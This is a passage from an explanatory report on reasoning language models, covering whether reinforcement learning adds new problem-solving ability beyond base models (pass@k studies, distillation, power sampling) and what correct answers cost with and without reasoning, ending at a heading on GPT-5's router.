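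Their explanation starts from the fact that most problems have little room to improve on pass@256. Raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 1% raises its pass@256 from 0 to about 92%, but raising the rate from 12.5% to 95% adds practically nothing. Even at 12.5%, the model almost never fails 256 times in a row.

During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, at which the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem makes already likely solutions even more likely, and can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

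The team then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal about correctness from such a group, but this version gave every wrong answer a negative score. Making the common wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for other answers, some of which may be right. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

A fuller version of the method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On the other three tests, its pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on all four tests, so a developer who wants the best single answer might prefer GRPO.

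Longer training on more varied problems may also take a model beyond what its base model can do, according to *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues say it found new patterns of reasoning after training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *ProRL* also suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models had explored enough. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported significant gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts.

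Yue's team saw pass@256 fall with longer training, but these results do not directly contradict that finding, because the team's experiment used a single set of 2,000 mathematics problems. Repeated training on the same problems may narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while training on more varied problems may widen it.

### Distillation and small amounts of help

Distillation seems to widen the set of problems a model can solve. Yue's team compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it, which was trained on R1's solutions. The distilled model had a clearly higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did not.

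This is probably because the teacher supplied solutions the student would almost never have found. However, the comparison covers only one distilled model, which learned from a much larger and more varied set of problems than the reinforcement learning experiments used.

It also doesn't show how R1, the teacher, acquired its ability. Distillation can expand what the student can solve even if reinforcement learning only made the teacher's existing solutions more likely.

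In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They had a student model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on those solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process twice.

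Across five models, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model's failures separately, and curriculum training made 226 of these solvable.

Some of that movement would happen by chance. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of its attempts has about a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and would probably succeed in another 256 attempts. But chance would move problems in both directions about equally. The total number unsolved fell to 350, so only about 38 problems went from solved to unsolved, while 226 went the other way.

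The training combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions, and the main comparison does not separate their effects. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256, while DeepSeek's earlier distilled model of about the same size scored 55.5% in single attempts. A short length limit or strict answer matching could produce such low scores, in which case some of the improvement may come from learning to finish and present an answer. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 at pass@256, is easier to interpret.

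### When reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Outsiders don't know exactly which problems a commercial base model saw before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training their own 100-million-parameter models from scratch, using only computer-generated word problems.

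Each problem was a network of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, and the number of operations measured its difficulty. The same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Because the software had generated every problem, it could check each step of a solution. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

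The base models learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then trained them with GRPO on problems in one of four ranges and measured the results with up to 128 attempts.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the team used for training. This matches what Yue's team found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved both measures on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20. The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, so it received some rewards, but it still had much to learn. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably produce these gains.

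A second experiment tested whether skills carried over to a new kind of story. The base models learned long problems in one setting but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in another. If the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting.

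A third stage between these two, called mid-training, can help. Developers continue ordinary next-token training, but on material closer to what the model will face in reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, models given mid-training and then reinforcement learning scored 10.8% higher on the hardest problems than models given reinforcement learning alone.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these conditions explain much of the disagreement. They say studies that use standard tests find little new ability because base models have already learned much about those problems, while studies that use less familiar tasks find more. This account fits the other results well, but it comes from tiny models doing school arithmetic. Contest problems often need an idea, which may be harder to build from known steps than a longer calculation.

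### Better sampling instead of training

If training mainly makes good solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model might have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method they call power sampling.

A language model gives every possible answer x a probability p(x). Power sampling aims to choose answers with probability proportional to p(x)ᵅ, with α set to 4. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the original model, it becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as probable. The method favours answers that already have a high probability under the model, without checking whether they are right.

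Low temperature, a common setting, does something similar one token at a time, but the results can differ. Suppose a model can begin with step a, which leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, or step b, which leads to two answers with 30% each. Sharpening only the first step's probabilities makes the model choose b about 84% of the time, because b starts at 60% and a at 40%. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers makes it choose a about 61% of the time, because a leads to the most probable answer.

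The exact calculation would require the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the new and old versions. It keeps one, usually the more probable. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block.

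The table shows single-attempt scores on MATH-500.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on both Qwen models and beat it on Phi, where GRPO barely helped. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature alone produced about two-thirds of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling. Running the base model with an unsuitable sampling setting can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of training.

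Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. Its pass@k on MATH-500 was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's when k was large.

The method takes a lot of computation, since it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as the final answer contains. Its mathematics results come from a fairly easy test, with answers averaging 679 tokens, so they do not show that better sampling could reproduce R1's reasoning, which runs to thousands of tokens, or its AIME scores.

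### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) approached the question partly with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, which researchers then try to label from the text that activates them. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a short period of reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features linked to arithmetic symbols, new steps and the marks around a final answer. It weakened features linked to the content of the problem.

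The team then artificially strengthened the same features in the base model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. In this experiment, then, much of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from presenting answers so that the grading program could find them.

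How a model presents its answer affects scores in other studies too. When Chen's team counted a response as correct if any boxed answer in it was correct, the base model's scores rose on all of their tests.

Du's team also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a related model had got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
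|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems. But these were grade-school problems that it solved on nearly a quarter of its attempts, so the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues treat as a modest improvement in reasoning itself. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue's position, finding that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's outputs without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

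### What small models leave unknown

Wen and colleagues note that most of these studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because reinforcement learning is expensive. Zhang's models had 100 million parameters, Du's had 1.5 billion, and Chen's and Cai's had 7 or 8 billion, while R1 has 671 billion. DeepSeek found that its smaller models gained little on the AIME from reinforcement learning, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

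The training runs were also short, and Chen's team limited answers to 3,072 tokens in training, while R1-Zero could eventually write 65,536. A 3,072-token limit gives a model little opportunity to learn the long process of trying, checking and starting again that distinguishes reasoning models.

The nearest evidence from a large model comes from equal-budget tests by Shojaee's team, in which R1 kept its lead over V3 on the AIME. That suggests R1 can solve a wider range of problems, but its training also included fine-tuning, and V3 is a chat model rather than a base model, so the result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published a base-model comparison for the models behind its 2026 research results.

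Long solutions make it harder to tell whether training added a new ability or made an existing one likelier to succeed. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct choices in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate for each choice to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. A test with 1,024 attempts per model would almost certainly show that only the trained model could solve the problem, even though the base model could already make each choice correctly.

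### Why rare solutions matter in use

Reinforcement learning raises pass@1, which benefits a user who asks only once. A base model's rare correct answer helps only if there is a way to pick it out from the wrong ones.

Majority voting usually cannot pick out a correct answer that appears only rarely. In the two-problem example, the base model gets B right only about 2.6 times in 256 attempts, so the right answer is unlikely to win a vote. Both models would then solve A and miss B, and the base model's 46-point lead at k = 256 would disappear.

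A second model that checks answers would have to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Among the base model's 256 attempts at B, it would accept about 2.6 right answers and 12.7 wrong ones, so only about 17% of accepted answers would be right. To raise that to roughly 90%, the checker could accept at most about one in a thousand wrong answers.

Formal proofs checked in Lean are the clearest exception. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and searches with a checker help most on problems a model solves only occasionally. Training that removes those occasional solutions can therefore make a model less useful for these methods even as its pass@1 improves.

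## What does a correct answer cost with and without reasoning?

A correct answer takes several times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. In two comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the ratios were about five and three. Prices per token vary much more than that between companies, so a correct answer from a reasoning model can still cost less. The cost of reaching a given score has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, but the cost of using the best available model has risen.

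### Three measures of cost

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, so the cost of one attempt is

cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Thinking tokens count as output. Contest problems are short, so output makes up nearly all of the bill, and the calculations here leave out input costs.

Cost per attempt ignores whether the answer was right. Dividing it by accuracy spreads the cost of the failures over the successes:

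cost per correct answer = c / p

where c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the share of attempts that are correct. A user deciding whether to switch from a chat model to a reasoning model also needs to know what the extra correct answers cost:

cost per additional correct answer = (c_R − c_C) / (p_R − p_C)

where R stands for the reasoning model and C for the chat model.

On DeepSeek's 366 contest problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. DeepSeek launched R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $15 per million in May 2024, according to the website Live in the Future. OpenAI charged $60 per million for o1, and the last column applies that price to R1's token count.

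| | GPT-4o at $15 | R1 at $2.19 | R1's tokens at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 1.1 cents | 1.9 cents | 53 cents |
| Cost per correct answer | 4.3 cents | 3.1 cents | 85 cents |
| Cost per additional correct answer, compared with GPT-4o | – | 2.3 cents | $1.39 |

An attempt by R1 cost nearly twice as much as one by GPT-4o, but R1 was right two and a half times as often, so each of its correct answers cost less. If R1 had been priced like o1, with the same token use and accuracy, each correct answer would have cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o's.

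Even R1's advantage depends on which GPT-4o price is used. In August 2024, OpenAI released a newer version of GPT-4o at $10 per million output tokens. If that version wrote as much and scored the same as the older one, each correct answer would cost 2.9 cents, slightly less than R1's.

Prices for reasoning were changing quickly at the time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, found that reasoning model tokens went from 83 times the price of chat model tokens to 0.51 times within two quarters, a drop it attributes to R1.

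The last column of the table is hypothetical because o1 may have written more or less than R1. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives some idea of o1's actual output, with figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On seven benchmarks, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million tokens. o1 used eight times the tokens at four times GPT-4o's price of $15 per million, so it cost about 32 times as much to run. On AIME 2024, o1's accuracy was eight times GPT-4o's. If the token ratio was the same on that exam, each correct answer from o1 cost about four times as much.

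### The same comparison in tokens

A company's prices depend on its profit margin and competitors as well as the computation its models use. Counting tokens instead of dollars removes the effect of pricing, though a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

Comparing a single model with thinking on and off also avoids that problem. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports such a test of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy was 53.0% with thinking off and 77.1% with it on, while the average answer grew from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens.

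| Comparison | Tokens per correct answer, chat | Tokens per correct answer, reasoning | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and R1 | 2,900 | 14,200 | 21,800 |
| Qwen 4B, thinking off and on | 3,700 | 11,300 | 28,200 |

R1 used about 4.9 times as many tokens per correct answer as GPT-4o. For the Qwen model, thinking multiplied the figure by about 3.1.

Each additional correct answer took even more tokens, between seven and eight times as many as a correct answer from the chat model in both comparisons. This is because a reasoning model also writes long chains for problems that the chat model would have solved quickly, which uses more tokens without adding correct answers.

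### What the averages leave out

Cost per correct answer implies that a user could pay for attempts until one succeeds. For a single problem that a model solves with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average. The calculation doesn't work for a set of problems with different success rates.

Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Solving both would take an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11.1 attempts, which is 5.6 per problem. Estimating from the model's average accuracy of 50% gives only two attempts per correct answer. If the model never solved the harder problem, no number of attempts would be enough, but the same estimate would still give about 2.2.

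GPT-4o's price of 4.3 cents per correct answer therefore applies only to the kind of problem it can solve. Giving it 16 votes per problem barely raised its score on this set, so spending the savings from its cheaper attempts on more attempts would not have produced the answers that only R1 found. Retrying also requires some way to recognise a correct answer.

Wrong answers can have a cost of their own. If each one costs the user L, the expected total cost of a question is

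c + (1 − p)L

The reasoning model has the lower total when L is greater than (c_R − c_C) / (p_R − p_C), which is the cost per additional correct answer. At the launch prices in the worked example, R1 was the better choice if a mistake cost more than 2.3 cents. At o1's price, the threshold would have been $1.39.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used this kind of calculation on difficult questions from MATH. Averaged over the models of each type, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents. That is a low threshold for professional work, where correcting an error may take someone several minutes. But an application that answers millions of questions may lose less than that on each wrong answer.

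### Small reasoning models and large chat models

A developer who wants better answers can use a larger chat model instead of adding reasoning. Boizard and colleagues trained small models on either reasoning or direct answers to the same prompts, and their results show how the two options compare.

The students, which had up to 14 billion parameters, learned only by imitating one teacher's text, without reinforcement learning. The prompts included 1.3 million on general subjects and 300,000 on mathematics. The team tested the students on 12 benchmarks and used another large model to judge the answers, because small models often present their answers badly. The whole project took about 70,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

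The 3-billion-parameter reasoning student nearly matched the 14-billion-parameter chat student in mathematics. But at the same model size, reasoning used about seven times as much inference compute as answering directly on open-ended questions.

Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a 14-billion-parameter chat model uses 14 units of computation per answer, a 3-billion-parameter chat model uses 3, and its reasoning counterpart uses about 3 × 7 = 21. By this rough estimate, the small reasoning model uses about 1.5 times as much computation as the large chat model for similar accuracy, but it needs much less memory, which could matter on a phone or laptop.

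Boizard's team plotted every student's accuracy against its inference computation. The Pareto frontier on such a chart is the set of models for which no other model is more accurate while using less computation. Chat students were on the frontier for every type of task. Larger reasoning students were closer to it, particularly above 7 billion parameters, where the chat students' gains were levelling off.

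So adding parameters usually improved a small model more efficiently than adding reasoning did. Reasoning becomes worth the extra compute when making a chat model larger no longer improves it much. The experiment stopped at 14 billion parameters, so it can't show how far the trend continues beyond that size. R1's large lead over V3 on the AIME suggests that it continues on hard mathematics, since both models have 671 billion parameters.

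On general multiple-choice tests, reasoning multiplied inference cost by about 10 to 15, and accuracy gains were smaller and less consistent than on open-ended questions.

Training on reasoning also takes more computation, because the examples are longer. No student model trained only on reasoning had the best accuracy for the amount of computation used to train it. Some students trained first on direct answers and then on reasoning did, with reasoning making up 25%, 50% or 75% of their examples.

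Student models trained from the start on a mix containing 25% to 50% reasoning examples did significantly better in mathematics than those trained only on direct answers. Their answers stayed short, which could reduce the compute needed for a correct answer. However, the results were unstable. Once reasoning made up more than half of the examples, the students abruptly switched to writing long chains of reasoning.

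The team also tried setting a token budget and abandoning any answer that exceeded it. This saved computation, but accuracy fell so much that the models ended up further from the frontier. Although longer answers were more often wrong, many of those cut off would presumably have been correct.

These results measure computation rather than dollars, and the student models were all trained to imitate one teacher model. Small models trained with reinforcement learning might use their tokens more efficiently.

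### Thinking modes on actuarial questions

*ActuBench* (Schmidt, April 2026) compared the standard and thinking versions of six models on 100 multiple-choice questions in actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and financial risk. The questions were the harder half of a pool of 200 that AI models had written, and nearly half of the 100 required a calculation.

Thinking raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost. Most other models gained one to four points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two.

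For Claude Opus 4.6, each correct answer cost about 4.1 times as much with thinking on as with it off. Each additional correct answer cost as much as about 28 attempts with thinking off. For a typical pair, it cost as much as roughly 43 such attempts, because thinking added so few correct answers for the extra money.

The test may have exaggerated the benefit of thinking because Schmidt told every model to reply with a single letter and no explanation. A model in thinking mode could work through the calculation before replying, while the standard version had to choose a letter without writing out any steps. Letting both versions write a few lines would probably have narrowed the gap.

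However, many models already scored close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve. A second set of 100 questions required calculations and had no answer options. The strongest reasoning models scored about 85% on this set, and strong models without reasoning scored about 70%. The 15-point gap partly reflects differences between the underlying models, but it is consistent with Boizard's finding that reasoning helps more when the model must produce the answer itself.

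With 100 questions, a difference of a few points between two models can easily be due to chance. Schmidt estimates the uncertainty at around six points either way for a model scoring near 90%.

Choosing a different model often saved more than turning thinking off. Four models tied for the highest multiple-choice score, 98%. Answering all 100 questions cost about nine cents with the cheapest of them and more than $1.50 with the most expensive. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 97% for a fraction of a cent. It is a reasoning model, but Schmidt counts it as a standard model and takes its result as evidence that thinking modes are not always the best value. The result is better evidence about the price of its tokens than about the value of reasoning.

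### What recent models cost on the AIME

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured the cost of correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The tests took place in July 2026 and limited each attempt to 64,000 output tokens.

| Model | Correct attempts | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer | Most expensive attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents | 8.9 cents |
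| Claude Sonnet 5, default setting | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents | 53 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents | 59 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents | $1.99 |

This comparison includes no chat model, so it shows the current price of a correct answer but not how much reasoning adds to that price. Claude Fable 5 solved two more problems than GPT-5.6 Terra, and its full run cost about $5.78 more. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $2.89, more than 13 times Fable's average. The two-problem difference could be due to chance.

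A few attempts accounted for much of the spending. Fable's most expensive attempt made up about 31% of its bill for all 30 problems, while half of its attempts cost less than about 10.5 cents each.

Sonnet attempts that explicitly requested high effort cost about one cent more on average than those that didn't, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The two Sonnet rows should be almost identical, since Anthropic's documentation gives high effort as the default. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy.

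Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models use more tokens when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right. A user who counts only the successful attempts will therefore underestimate the cost by more than the error rate suggests.

### Why listed prices mislead

A low price per token does not guarantee a low bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of eight models with what they actually cost to run on nine sets of tasks. The table shows the results for 60 AIME problems. The listed price is the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, as of February 2026.

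| Model | Listed price | Cost of 60 AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.25 | $0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $3.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $3.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | $6.00 | $0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $8.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $6.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $9.45 |

Eight models form 28 pairs, and in five of these the model with the lower listed price cost more to run on the AIME. Three of the five involve Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that Chen's team ran without a thinking phase. Its tokens cost more than those of GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash or Kimi K2.5, but it wrote far fewer. Chen's team analysed cost separately from accuracy, so their results can't show which of these models had the cheapest correct answers.

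Across all nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. A revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) covers 12 sets, including work by AI agents, and reports 32%.

The most extreme reversal was again between a reasoning model and one with thinking off. Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, despite its lower listed price. Reversals between two reasoning models could also be large. On the same test, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, although its listed price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

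One AIME problem shows how this happens. Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers match and the grand prize if all four do. The problem asks for the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. The exam asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 116.

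GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved the problem by the same method. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens, including 461 of thinking, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335, including 11,749 of thinking. GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash's cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million. Gemini 3 Flash's answer cost more because it used 12 times as many tokens, while GPT-5.2's price per token was only 4.7 times as high.

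Chen and colleagues tested whether thinking tokens generally caused the reversals by recalculating every bill as if thinking were free. The average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28, so thinking explains most of the mismatch. Differences in the length of prompts and visible answers may account for much of the rest.

The cost of a single answer is also hard to predict. Chen's team ran each of three models six times on each AIME problem. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. On one problem, GPT-5 mini's longest run used 9.7 times as many as its shortest.

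Some of the variation comes from the question itself, so the researchers tried to estimate each question's cost from similar earlier questions. Their estimates were off by an average of 3.1 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for always guessing the model's average cost. Random differences between runs limit how accurate these estimates can be, but they matter less for a large batch of questions, where expensive and cheap runs partly balance out. A developer can therefore learn more from a trial run on a sample of real questions than from a price list.

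### Waiting time

Reasoning also takes time. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 2.5 Flash took 0.43 seconds to produce its first token with reasoning off and 14.94 seconds with it on, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

If a person earning $30 an hour sits idle for those extra 14.5 seconds, the delay costs about 12 cents, six times what R1's tokens cost for an average contest problem. If the person does something else in the meantime, or the work runs overnight, the delay may cost almost nothing.

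A long chain takes more time than several short attempts run in parallel, even when the total number of tokens is the same. At 50 tokens per second, R1's average chain of 8,793 tokens would take nearly three minutes. Twelve separate answers of 711 tokens each use almost as many tokens in total, but could all finish in about 14 seconds if they ran at the same time.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* puts a price on waiting as well as on mistakes. It looked for the best individual model at each combination of prices, rather than comparing the average models of each type. When a minute of waiting cost up to $5, reasoning models were generally the best choice if a mistake cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100. Waiting prices of $5 and $10 a minute are very high, equal to wages of $300 and $600 an hour.

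### How quickly the cost of a fixed score is falling

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen so quickly that calculations based on launch prices soon go out of date. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that this cost has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method finds the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. For example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Roodman and Bye call it o3, but the date matches o3-mini. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached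 about the same score for $0.0004 a question. He puts the decline at about 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

Researchers at MIT had found a slower decline. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of a fixed score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time, then fitted the equation

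log(cost) = β₀ + β₁·log(p / (1 − p)) + β₂·t

where p is accuracy and t is time in years. β₂ measures how the cost changes over time when accuracy stays the same. A β₂ of −2.46, for instance, means that the cost falls by a factor of e^2.46, or about 11.7, each year.

That result is for OTIS Mock AIME, the practice exam, and has a 90% interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for GPQA Diamond was 5.3. Epoch AI's figure of 13 is well inside the interval for mathematics, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

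They also cover different tests and periods. Roodman's estimate begins in 2023 and includes models from 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so averages over different mixes of scores can differ considerably.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was much less certain, ranging from 9 to 900 times a year. It tracked the price per token instead of the cost of completing a test, which exaggerates the savings from a reasoning model that uses many cheap tokens. Gundlach's team gives this difference as one reason for its lower figures, along with a later starting date and data on many more models.

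The MIT researchers also tried to explain the decline. On Mock AIME, costs fell 11.7-fold a year for all models but 4.7-fold for open-weight models, which any company can run and sell. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 2.5, to growing competition among sellers of closed models. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4. That leaves a factor of about 3.3 for better algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation. The split is approximate because open and closed models may differ in ways other than competition.

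Newer models also reach the same result with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much, but the total still fell from around $190 to $70.

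That article responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that reinforcement learning creates a lasting cost. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but must pay for a long chain of reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Epoch AI agrees that the cost per use can be high at first, but expects it to fall quickly as smaller models learn to do the same work. It also acknowledges that benchmarks may make the decline look faster than it is, because small distilled models do unusually well on them.

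Although any given level of performance has become cheaper to reach, Gundlach's team found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by about 3 to 18 times a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement requires a hundred times as much computation, the total cost still rises tenfold.

Higher spending explains less of the progress in mathematics than in science. Top scores rose 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 14% faster on Mock AIME. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning improved mathematical ability without directly making inference more expensive. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the long chains that such training produces, but the later fall in token use on FrontierMath shows that models can also improve without longer chains.

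What buyers pay depends on whether they keep the same standard or move to better models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, token prices fell by about 52% a year over 2025 and 2026, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. The index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, but it shifted the estimated annual price decline by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the decline.

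## Do separate chat and reasoning models still exist?

At the largest AI companies, chat and reasoning are now mostly two settings of one model, though some developers still release them separately. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a November test of 21 open models that handle images and text, found that 13 had an official thinking mode and eight could run only with thinking off. Merging the two has also made it harder to measure what reasoning adds, because a model often reasons at length even with its thinking switched off.

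### One model with a switch

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could either answer almost at once or think first, on 24 February 2025. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2025) calls it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Developers could also limit the number of thinking tokens. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be part of the main model, just as people use a single brain for both quick replies and careful thought.

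Alibaba's Qwen3 followed that spring. Until then, Alibaba's users had to switch between a chat model, Qwen2.5, and a reasoning model, QwQ. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company combined both functions in one model. It first trained its larger models to reason, using worked examples and then GRPO on 3,995 problems. It then fine-tuned them on a mix of long reasoning and direct answers. A flag in the prompt set whether the model reasoned at length or answered directly, and each direct answer followed an empty thinking section.

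The merger made the 32-billion-parameter model slightly worse at mathematics. With thinking on, its AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8% before the merger to 81.4% in the finished model. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model on hard problems, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

Alibaba's early Qwen3 models had a switch to turn thinking on or off. Alibaba later released a separate chat version, then brought the switch back in Qwen3.5 (Marie, 2026, *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*).

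### GPT-5's router

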